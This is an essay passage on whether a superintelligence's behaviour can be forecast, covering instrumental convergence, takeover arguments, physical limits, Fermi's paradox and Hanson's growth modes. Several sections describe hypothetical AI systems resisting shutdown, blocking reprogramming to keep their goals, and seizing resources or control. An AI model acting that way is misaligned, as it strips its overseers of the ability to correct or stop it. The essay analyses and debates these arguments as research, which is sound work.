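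*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that a program which modifies itself must supply a proof with each modification, so that people can still prove things about the system as it changes. If a separate checker that never changed verified these proofs, no version of the program would need to trust its successor's reasoning. But the checker could only enforce properties that someone had stated precisely.

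Löb's theorem is an obstacle to a designer who wants a proof, but a forecaster doesn't need one. The successor's proofs may all be correct even if the designer can't prove that they are. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic although arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and chess players expect a player rated 800 points higher to beat them without needing a proof. A forecaster can often act on a probability of 99 percent, but a designer may want much more certainty before building something it can't correct afterwards.

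### What the forecaster has to know

The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport only because the friend wants to get there, can get there, and has an aim the passenger understands. If any of these conditions is missing, the prediction may fail.

If the friend secretly wants the visitor to stay another day, then knowing the city well makes the friend better at missing the flight. More generally, if $A$ means that the agent has the aim the forecaster thinks it has, and $R$ is the predicted result, then

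$$P(R) = P(A)\,P(R \mid A) + \big(1 - P(A)\big)\,P(R \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose an agent reaches $R$ 99 percent of the time if it aims for $R$ and 1 percent of the time if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure of the aim should be about 89 percent sure of $R$. If the agent becomes more capable and these figures change to 99.9 and 0.1 percent, the forecast rises only to about 90 percent. Once an agent is very capable, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about its aim.

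Arbital suggests inferring an agent's aim by looking for a short description of what its past actions achieved. But the same actions may fit several aims. A driver who has taken the same visitor to the airport five times may want the visitor to catch the flights, or may just work at the airport. Both explanations fit all five trips but lead to different forecasts for the driver's day off.

Yampolskiy adds that people may know a real system's aim only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. He also points out that any desirable state of the world can be reached in infinitely many ways, most of which are unsafe or have bad side effects. A passenger can be sure that a friend will drive them to the airport without knowing whether the friend will speed past a school on the way. Under Vingean uncertainty, we can be confident about the results an agent is aiming for, but not about the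 other results of its actions. If a superintelligence ran the world, those other results might include most of what humans care about.

The agent also has to be capable enough for the task, and on some tasks more ability hardly helps. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can explore the whole game. A real opponent could still win by distracting or bribing the other player, though. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either, because all wrong guesses look equally bad. Even a superintelligence might do no better than a human unless it found some way around the password.

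A reader of the same article complained that it switched between extremely powerful agents and agents that were better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The results of the extremely powerful agents are easier to forecast. If an agent is brilliant at engineering but poor at judging people, a forecaster who knows its aim still has to work out which of these abilities the aim will require.

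The last condition is that the forecaster can describe the aim. Arbital gives the example of someone from the eleventh century looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a room, because it depends on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet. But if they knew what "cool" means, and learned that the designer wanted the room to be cool and was very good at achieving such aims, they could predict a cool room without understanding the machine.

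An aim can be as unfamiliar as the means. If the designer had been trying to reduce errors in a quantum computer, the same person could have predicted only that the designer would succeed at something. People could correctly predict that a superintelligence will get whatever it wants without learning anything about the world they will live in. If the comprehension premise is true of aims as well as methods, this may be the only prediction they can make.

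Finney used insects to argue that humans might foresee simple aspects of far greater minds, and his example raises the same issue about description. In an exchange with colleagues, he asked whether an insect's model of the world predicts people "in the terms captured by the model itself". A butterfly's model might contain little more than flowers, hunger and possible threats, with people among the threats.

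He described the insects' models as successful in the respects that insects care about. But an insect's model can leave out things that matter a great deal to the insect. Cockroaches could not foresee poisoned bait, which manufacturers sweetened with glucose because cockroaches liked it. The bait killed many of the cockroaches that ate it, and by the early 1990s some populations had evolved to avoid glucose. People are much better placed than cockroaches because they can at least think about poison in general before they meet a particular one. But Finney's argument does not show that the results people can describe in advance will include the ones that matter most to them.

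### Easy and hard predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this idea central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about superintelligence. They divide predictions into easy and hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will go. Similarly, they claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, as a strong chess program would beat an amateur, but they don't claim to know how or when.

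The chess comparison supports that claim well if a superintelligence is trying to take something that humans are trying to keep. In chess, though, everyone knows the program's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will know a superintelligence's goals, because training rewards a system's behaviour without determining the goals it ends up with. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sweeteners with hardly any calories, which would have been very hard to predict from observing those ancestors.

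Yudkowsky and Soares can't start from a known aim, as the airport passenger can, because a superintelligence's aim is hard to predict. They argue that the result is still easy to predict, because nearly any aim would lead to human extinction. In their view, a superintelligence could use the Earth's matter and energy for almost anything and would have little reason to leave them to people. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. It also relies on an assumption about which final goals training is likely to produce.

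Critics mostly attack that assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to the book, objected that a system whose aims differ somewhat from the intended ones won't necessarily try to take over, and that developers have ways of shaping a system that natural selection lacked. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already rejected arguments that a system's aims will probably be dangerous because most possible aims are. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a neural network that fits its training examples should fail on new ones, because far more of the possible networks would fail than succeed. In practice, trained networks often do well on new examples. On this view, people don't know enough about the aims of trained systems to make the easy prediction.

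A defender of the book could reply that not knowing the winning lottery numbers doesn't give a ticket an even chance of winning. Likewise, if only a tiny fraction of possible aims are acceptable, people who don't know which aims training will produce should expect unacceptable ones. The reply is unconvincing because people know that every lottery combination is equally likely, but nobody knows the corresponding odds for the aims that training produces.

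## What physical limits, competition and goals allow us to predict

People can look for predictions that hold whatever a superintelligence wants. Several of Vinge's critics did this in 1998. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. For Nielsen, a future is unpredictable only if people have to give every possibility the same probability. He thought it ridiculous to claim this about a world dominated by superintelligent machines, since people could at least rule some possibilities out.

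### What physics and mathematics rule out

Nielsen's first example came from special relativity. If anyone could send signals faster than light, they could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this happens and several reasons to think it can't, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for a superintelligence too. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a superintelligence that appears on Earth in 2040 can't affect that star before 2044 or get a reply from there before 2048.

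Nielsen's second example was quantum cloning. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device could copy both basic states of a quantum bit, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|1\rangle|1\rangle$. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a device's effect on a sum of states is the sum of its effects on each. Leaving out constants, the device would therefore do this to a combination of the two:

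$$|0\rangle + |1\rangle \;\rightarrow\; |0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

But two copies of the combination would be

$$\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big)\big(|0\rangle + |1\rangle\big) = |0\rangle|0\rangle + |0\rangle|1\rangle + |1\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle$$

These are different states, so the device fails on combinations. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people could discover many more limits on future technology by working out the consequences of theories they already have.

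His third example was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations, and the problem is to work out its output from a short set of rules describing its wiring. Rules that label each operation with 300 binary digits can describe a circuit of $2^{300}$ (about $2 \times 10^{90}$) operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no efficient method for ordinary computers solves every case. Nielsen wrote that they had also proved this for quantum computers, but it is widely believed rather than proved. The proof is about the hardest cases, so a superintelligence might still solve many of the cases it cared about.

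In his reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were unattainable.

These exclusions assume that present theories are right about the conditions in which a superintelligence would operate. Even if the theories are right, the exclusions don't help predict which of the remaining futures will happen. The speed of light, for example, doesn't determine whether there will be people on Earth in 2044. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

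### Competition among many agents

Economists can make some predictions about institutions if many agents compete. Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* considers minds made by scanning human brains and running them as computer programs. Suppose a copy of such a mind costs $c$ an hour to run and can earn a wage of $w$ an hour. As long as $w$ is higher than $c$, someone can profit by making another copy. The new copies compete for work and push the wage down until it is close to $c$, however brilliant the copies are. Making this forecast requires knowing the price of computing, but it doesn't require understanding any of the copies' thoughts.

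The forecast can hold even if most minds refuse to be copied on such terms, because it depends on which choices spread, not on what any particular mind chooses. Suppose a willing type of mind leaves 10 percent more copies each month than a reluctant type. The willing type will grow from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about eight years, even if the total number of minds stays the same.

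Anders Sandberg, another of Vinge's commentators in 1998, applied the economic principle of comparative advantage. A group that is better at everything can still gain by specialising in what it does best and trading with a much less advanced group for the rest. This suggests that superintelligent minds might trade with people, but not that people would earn enough to live on. If a copy can do someone's job for a dollar an hour, employers have no reason to pay that person much more. The principle also doesn't explain why the advanced group would trade for things it could take.

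These predictions depend on there being many rival agents, none of which can change the rules. A single superintelligence that controlled every copy could limit the number of copies. Rival agents could also agree to limit copying and punish anyone who broke the agreement. Bostrom thought that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but he suspected that there might not be several of them. In a comment that year, Yudkowsky went further and doubted whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources. Hanson's reasoning can't settle how many competitors there will be, because their number is one of its premises.

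### What the makers wanted

If one superintelligence is in charge, or a group with the same values, a forecaster can ask what it was made to want. The track hypothesis, from Bostrom's *Attractors and Values* (1997), holds that history has only a few likely destinations if influential agents have only a few ultimate desires between them. This is because, as technology improves, people and their successors become better at understanding the consequences of their actions and more able to make the world match their desires. Bostrom called the destinations attractors and the courses of development that lead to them tracks.

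He illustrated this with a story he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions, A or B, emerges and wins so many converts that it takes over the Earth. It then turns as much of the universe as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god. Someone who knew that religion A had won could predict the centrifuges and their inscriptions, but not when or exactly how they would be built.

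Bostrom's more serious candidates for ultimate values included as much pleasure as possible, as much reproduction as possible, and the average of what people now wish they desired. He also included annihilation, which hardly anyone wants, though a track could still end there. In a July 1997 message, he wrote that one could argue that the deepest desires of influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence would determine everything that happened afterwards in a growing sphere around the Earth.

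In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom states the hypothesis as a forecasting method. The forecaster lists the values that many of the most influential people will probably hold when the first superintelligence arrives, then works out what the world would look like with as much of each value as possible. For example, if they value pleasure, matter within reach will gradually be arranged to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom admits that it might be hard to work out what that arrangement would look like.

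The method works only if the superintelligence ends up with the values its makers intended. In 1998 Bostrom thought it would, unless they made a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could plausibly want to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one that did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he thought makers could easily build one with a similar goal without meaning to, and that existential catastrophe was the "default outcome".

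A small mistake in specifying a superintelligence's values could lead to a very different world. That could happen even if, as in Bostrom's picture, civilisations can take different routes to the same attractor and a forecaster can ignore many details of how they get there. A superintelligence that maximises total pleasure might fill the universe with happy beings, while one that maximises average pleasure might prefer a single ecstatic one. The two instructions differ by one word, and few people would notice the difference in everyday life.

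### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. The first is through design. If its makers succeed in giving it a goal, people can expect it to pursue that goal. The second is through inheritance, because a mind copied from a human brain might keep the human's motives. Both depend on knowing something about where the goals came from. The third, through convergent instrumental reasons, is supposed to work even for someone who knows nothing about the superintelligence's goals.

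Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this idea, known as instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued for a version of it in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. He and Bostrom both expected an advanced system to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve nearly anything else. On this view, a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of π would try to get more computers and stop people from switching it off.

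Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and the attempt might fail. It is also easy to think of goals that don't favour the things on Bostrom's list. An agent that only wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery.

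Bostrom claimed only that such goals are likely, so Gallow tests the claim by drawing an agent's desires at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random value. These values are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is equally likely to fall above or below it. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability that option $A$ leads to world $W$. If the random values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of $A$ varies from one random agent to another with standard deviation

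$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The standard deviation of an option's expected utility is $\sigma$ if the option leads to one world for certain, and $\sigma/2$ if it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The certain option is therefore more likely to be either very good or very bad by the agent's standards, which makes it more likely to be the best one available. An agent with one certain option and two four-way options will choose the certain one about 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 30 percent.

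The bias towards leaving less to chance is weak, and it may not favour the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will later choose to do, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards keeping more choices open, but concludes that together they support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

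The assumption that the values of different worlds are independent is hard to accept, because an agent that wants paperclips will probably value two worlds similarly if both contain a trillion paperclips. When a critic objected to the assumptions, Gallow asked which probability distribution to use instead. This is a fair question for anyone who says that "most" goals favour gaining power, because that claim needs a distribution too.

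*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis without assuming independence. Tarsney calls a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes a lottery, and treats an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent's goals are again random, and each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The results depend on what "wider" means.

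| How the lotteries open to the agent under option A compare with those under option B | Chance that it chooses A over B |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | More than 50 percent |
| A extends B's range in every direction | Practically 100 percent |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, but only after swapping some outcomes' labels | At least 50 percent |

Survival roughly fits the first row. Once an agent is destroyed, it can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and usually many others too. More money or energy might fit the second row if it helped the agent whatever its goal was.

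Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. An agent that seizes a power station, for example, may gain electricity but lose people's cooperation. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options, and concludes that the thesis may have limited use for prediction. It also treats all outcomes alike, even though agents usually value similar outcomes similarly.

Tarsney argues that the thesis is more useful if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Suppose an agent can accept the world as it is or try to take control. If it succeeds, it gets its favourite outcome, worth 1, and if it fails, its least favourite, worth 0. If its chance of success is $p$, trying is worth $p$ on average, so it will try whenever the present world is worth less than $p$. If the present world's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent with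 random goals has a 10 percent chance of trying when $p$ is 0.1 and a 90 percent chance when $p$ is 0.9.

Bostrom worries most about this situation, in which a superintelligence faces much weaker opponents. But the calculation leaves out goals that forbid taking control or concern only the next few minutes, and training might produce many such goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's criticism by arguing that the case for power-seeking needs more substantial assumptions about the agents, including technical ones about how they are built. Anyone who uses instrumental convergence to predict what a superintelligence will do therefore needs to know something about its goals.

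Other critics target particular parts of the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rational agents must preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about an agent that has already changed. But a paperclip maximiser that learns on Monday that someone will reprogram it on Tuesday still wants paperclips on Monday. If it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, it will try to prevent the change.

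### Methods that nobody would recognise

All four kinds of prediction may fail if a superintelligence knows important facts about the world that people don't. The medieval reader of an air conditioner's blueprint lacked such facts. Arbital contrasts the air conditioner with solutions such as bringing cool water from a river into the house, which someone in the eleventh century might not have thought of but would have understood at once.

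*Strong uncontainability* defines an agent as strongly uncontainable in a field if it can use methods that depend on causes people can't yet model, so that people wouldn't expect its plan to succeed even after hearing every step. The entry gives two reasons to expect this of a superintelligence. The first is that some fields are complicated and only partly understood. For example, people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another, so there are probably many more to find. The second is that people in the tenth century couldn't have worked out the limits of what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

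Instrumental convergence may let us predict that a superintelligence will seek resources, but not which ones. Someone in the tenth century could have predicted that people a thousand years later would want resources, and would probably have thought of land, gold and horses. They couldn't have predicted uranium mines or auctions of radio frequencies. If a superintelligence knows physics that people don't, people may likewise not know which resources to protect.

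The usual reply is that people understand some fields well enough to know what no agent could do in them. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons but don't remove protons from the nucleus, so even a superintelligence couldn't make gold from lead by mixing chemicals.

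The historical argument is weaker here, because people in the tenth century had no theory of matter tested as precisely as ours. When physicists replace a well-tested theory, the new one must also explain the old one's successes. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but the two predict almost exactly the same path for a thrown ball. A superintelligence might replace our theory of atoms, but its theory would still have to explain why centuries of alchemy produced no gold.

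The limit applies only to chemistry, though. In 2025 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei had produced about 86 billion gold nuclei over several years, weighing roughly 29 trillionths of a gram in total. A superintelligence that wanted gold could also buy it or steal it. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* makes a similar point about chess, where a player can switch pieces while the opponent isn't looking.

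People can be more confident in a limit that covers the whole physical world, such as the speed of light or the conservation of energy, because a machine can't go outside it. But limits this general are little help in predicting what will happen to people. More specific limits, such as what someone can do from inside a locked room, help more but are much easier to get round.

### The silent sky

In 1998 Bostrom confidently predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction, in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physical limits allow this, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect it, because most of the matter and energy an agent could use is far from Earth. If rival agents were competing, those that spread would come to outnumber those that did not.

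If this reasoning applies to superintelligences from Earth, it also applies to any that arose elsewhere. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) uses an estimate of about $10^{10}$ habitable planets in the galaxy and supposes that a civilisation expands at a tenth of the speed of light. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at that speed would take around a million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a civilisation that started even slightly earlier than ours could have reached Earth long ago. But astronomers have found no sign of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was.

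Vinge had suggested that other civilisations had been through their own singularities and become too strange for anyone to interact with. If people can't understand superhuman minds, this would explain why we have found no sign of these civilisations. Bostrom rejected the suggestion because it conflicts with the prediction of a colonisation wave, in which such civilisations would rebuild every planet they reached and so be noticed.

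Bostrom's argument is stronger if there have been many such civilisations. People don't have to understand a civilisation to notice that it is dismantling a planet. For us to have seen none, every one of them would have to be strange in a way that kept it out of sight. If there had been a thousand, each with an independent 99 percent chance of staying unnoticed, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Vinge himself came to think that the silence would be better explained if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves. But a superintelligence that destroyed the species that built it would still be there to colonise space.

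The absence of any sign of alien civilisations does not count against Bostrom's prediction if few or none have existed. He adopted Hanson's term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all habitable planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter is an early step, such as the origin of life, this absence is no evidence against a future wave of expansion from Earth. If the filter comes after a civilisation reaches the human level, something prevents the wave or keeps others from noticing it.

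*Strong uncontainability* treats the lack of any sign of alien civilisations as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, because such travel would have allowed civilisations from much more of the universe to reach Earth. But this inference assumes that civilisations which can spread usually do. It also fails if Vinge was right that they become too strange to notice, because we could then infer nothing from the empty sky about how fast they can travel.

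Bostrom argued that the choice would be harder to avoid if we discovered that life had started independently on Mars, because life would then presumably be common throughout the galaxy. At least one of four claims would have to be false: that simple life has a significant chance of leading to a technological civilisation, that such civilisations soon learn to build self-copying probes, that a significant share of them would use the probes to colonise space, or that people would notice if they did.

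## Broad trends and particular events in forecasts

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, but he didn't try to predict which star it would reach first. Many good forecasts likewise predict a broad trend but not the particular events within it. In January, anyone in Chicago can predict that July will be warmer, although no meteorologist can predict whether it will rain there on 10 July.

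### Weather and climate

Meteorologists can't forecast the weather far ahead because small errors grow. In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a simple model of moving air in which two runs that began almost identically soon had nothing in common. Suppose errors double every $\tau$ days. A forecaster who starts with an error of $\epsilon$ and can tolerate an error of $E$ can then see ahead for a number of days equal to

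$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{\epsilon}$$

If errors double every two days and the initial error is 1 percent of the largest tolerable error, a weather forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add less than a week. Lorenz later argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, so even nearly perfect measurements wouldn't extend useful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

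Climate is the average weather over decades, together with its usual range of variation. Chicago is warmer in July than in January because the Sun is higher and the days are longer. Both follow from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which hardly changes in a human lifetime, so forecasters can predict a warmer July without working out the weather of every day before it. Climatologists can also make forecasts for changed conditions if they know what the change will be. Extra carbon dioxide traps heat and warms the planet, regardless of the weather on any particular day. But the warming by 2100 depends on how much fossil fuel people burn, which climate models take as an input.

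Averages are also easier to predict when they combine many separate details. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about $10^{25}$ air molecules, whose chaotic paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, but whose overall pressure hardly varies. If $n$ quantities vary independently, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $10^{25}$ molecules, that is about a third of a trillionth of $\sigma$.

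This works only if the details are independent. If every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of just 0.01, the average never varies by less than a tenth of $\sigma$, however many quantities go into it.

A world run by superintelligence would be hard to forecast in the way physicists forecast air pressure. Billions of people's decisions now shape history, and many of their quirks cancel out. If a single superintelligence steers events, as Vinge's first premise allows, its quirks affect everything at once and nothing cancels them. Isaac Asimov used this idea in his *Foundation* stories, where mathematicians successfully forecast the history of a galactic empire from the behaviour of its enormous population, until one mutant who can control other people's emotions ruins the forecast. When one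 powerful mind has that much influence, a forecaster has to know what it wants.

### Systems without a shortcut

Some systems seem to be unpredictable for a different reason. Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of cells that can be black or white. At each step, every cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

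Under many of these rules, the row soon settles down or repeats itself. Others keep producing patterns that look random, or structures that move about and collide in complicated ways. Wolfram suggested that most of the complicated rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds a later row much faster than running the rule. Rule 110 is a proven case. It can carry out any computation if given the right starting row, so a general shortcut for it would also solve the halting problem.

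Wolfram thought that irreducible systems were common in nature and that this was why scientists find complex systems hard to model. If human history is irreducible, waiting may be the quickest way to learn how it turns out.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that this assumes forecasters want every detail. Usually they want only a coarse-grained description, one that keeps averages or large-scale features and ignores the rest. To see whether irreducible systems could be predictable at that level, Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells without using the original ones. If $f$ is one step of the original rule, $g$ is one step of the new rule and $P$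 is the operation that turns blocks into coarse cells, then for every starting row $a$ and every number of steps $t$ they required

$$P\big(f^{\,Nt}(a)\big) = g^{\,t}\big(P(a)\big)$$

Running the full system and then blurring the result must give exactly the same answer as blurring the starting row and then running the simpler system.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and treated each group as one coarse cell, coloured black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Rule 128 is easy to predict. A stretch of ten black coarse cells, for instance, loses one cell at each end every step and disappears after five steps.

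Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, shows that small differences need not spoil such a forecast. Changing a few cells in the starting row of rule 146 can cause differences that spread without limit. But if the change leaves the coarse cells unchanged, the coarse forecast stays exactly right forever. So showing that the effects of a small change keep spreading doesn't prove that a system's large-scale future is unpredictable.

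Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether the other 16 had none or their computers weren't powerful enough to find one. The 240 successes also differ greatly in how informative they are.

| Rule | What a coarse cell records | What the coarse description predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 184, a simple model of traffic | Whether two stretches of road contain no cars, one car or two | Where the road is empty, flowing or jammed |
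| 146 | Whether three cells are all black | How long large black stretches last |
| 110 | Whether five cells read white, black, white, black, white | That this pattern never appears after the start |

The traffic description would be useful to a driver, but the description of rule 146 soon leaves little to predict. If each cell starts black or white at random, one coarse cell in eight is black at first, one in 512 after a single coarse step, and one in about 33,000 after two. The random-looking pattern underneath continues, but the coarse picture is almost entirely white. The forecast for rule 110 is completely reliable but gives almost no information. Rule 110 was also the only one of the 256 rules that had been proved irreducible, so among these simple rules the finding that irreducible systems can be predictable depended on this trivial case.

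In the longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example outside the 256 rules, a cellular automaton with 14 colours that can carry out any computation. When they filled in the unused parts of its rule in a particular way, they could reduce it to four colours that never change. The reduced version shows where three kinds of lasting structure are, but not the complicated activity around them. They also tested thousands of random rules and found evidence that almost every rule has some coarse-graining at a large enough scale, but they couldn't prove it.

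Even if every system has a predictable coarse description, that description may not be the one forecasters need. The system determines which descriptions are predictable, and forecasters can choose only among those. Someone who wants to know whether people will survive the arrival of superintelligence won't be helped by a forecast of something else. The answer may be as predictable as traffic jams, or as hard to predict as the state of one particular cell of rule 110 after a million steps.

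### Popper on knowledge and trends

Unlike a row of cells that follows the same rule forever, people learn things that change how they act. The philosopher Karl Popper used this point against Marxists and others who claimed to have found the laws of historical development. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods.

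The claim about knowledge resembles Vinge's Principle. If someone could write down next century's theory of gravity today, along with good reasons to believe it, they would already have discovered it. But people can sometimes predict how fast a field will advance without knowing what anyone will discover. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he couldn't have described the inventions that made it happen.

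Some of Marx's defenders reply that he described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. A writer in Mises Wire sets this reply aside, because Popper claimed to refute any view that purports to predict the course of history. Popper did accept conditional forecasts, such as a forecast that a certain policy will cause a shortage. He denied only that people could forecast historical developments to the extent that new knowledge affects them.

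Popper's argument involves no minds greater than human ones and applied just as well in 1657, when nobody could have foreseen electricity, so it can't show that the future will become harder to predict when superintelligence arrives. Vinge could add that a superintelligence would produce new knowledge much faster. That would support the moderate claim, but it wouldn't rule out forecasts about things that new knowledge doesn't affect.

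Popper also argued that trends are not laws. A law of nature holds in every case it covers, and scientists can test it on new cases. A trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only while the conditions behind it last. Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decisions, quotes his example of a caterpillar. Watching a single caterpillar grow, however carefully, wouldn't help people predict that it would turn into a butterfly. Someone who had seen other caterpillars could predict it easily, but there is only one human history to watch. The 1960 population formula failed in the way Popper described when people started having fewer children.

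Some members of the accelerating-change school try to refute the strong claim by extending a trend past the singularity. They must assume that the trend doesn't depend on humans doing the inventing, or on anything else that superintelligence would change. But according to the strong claim, nobody can know this in advance. Even if the extended trend turns out to be right, it can't persuade someone who doubts the assumption.

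A trend can also continue after losing one of the conditions that supported it. Someone in 1950 who thought that progress in computing depended on vacuum tubes would have expected it to stop when engineers could no longer improve them. But engineers switched to transistors, and the trend continued. Forecasters need a pattern that has already survived changes as large as the one they are trying to forecast beyond.

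### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson made the best-known attempt to find a pattern that includes the great changes in how people live. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he combined estimates of world economic output over two million years and found that three periods of steady exponential growth fitted them well: foraging (which he called hunting), farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth rate was over a hundred times that of the one before.

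| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next, if the pattern continues | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson concluded that the data "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century, with output doubling in days instead of years. This answers part of Popper's objection, because Hanson assumes only that the next great change will resemble earlier ones in timing and size, not that the conditions of the industrial economy will last.

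Three modes give only two changes to learn from. Suppose that the two speed-ups are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard 95 percent prediction interval for a third speed-up then runs from a factor of about 0.5 to about 68,000, so the next doubling time could be anything from 12 years, which would be a slowdown, to 49 minutes. The interval is so wide because two speed-ups are very little evidence of how much speed-ups vary.

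Hanson's estimates also changed a great deal. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used a different model and put a switch to much faster growth roughly a century and a half away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he said it might come within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. That message puts the present economy's doubling time at 15 years. The 6.3 years in the table is the doubling time his later model assigns to industry once it has fully taken over. With 15 years instead of 6.3, the same method predicts that the economy will double in about three to thirteen weeks in the next growth mode.

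The data are also poor, because nobody measured world output in 5000 BC and modern estimates rely on guesses about population. Hanson reported that a sum of four exponentials fitted about as well as his three modes, and other economists have fitted the same history with a single accelerating curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight such trends deserve, and whether forecasters should rely on the long acceleration or the slower growth of recent decades.

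The pattern also can't continue for long. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 300-fold in about four months, and by then another mode would be due, with output doubling every couple of hours. Each mode would be far shorter than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Some condition behind the pattern must eventually fail, and Hanson's data can't show whether that will happen before or after the next change.

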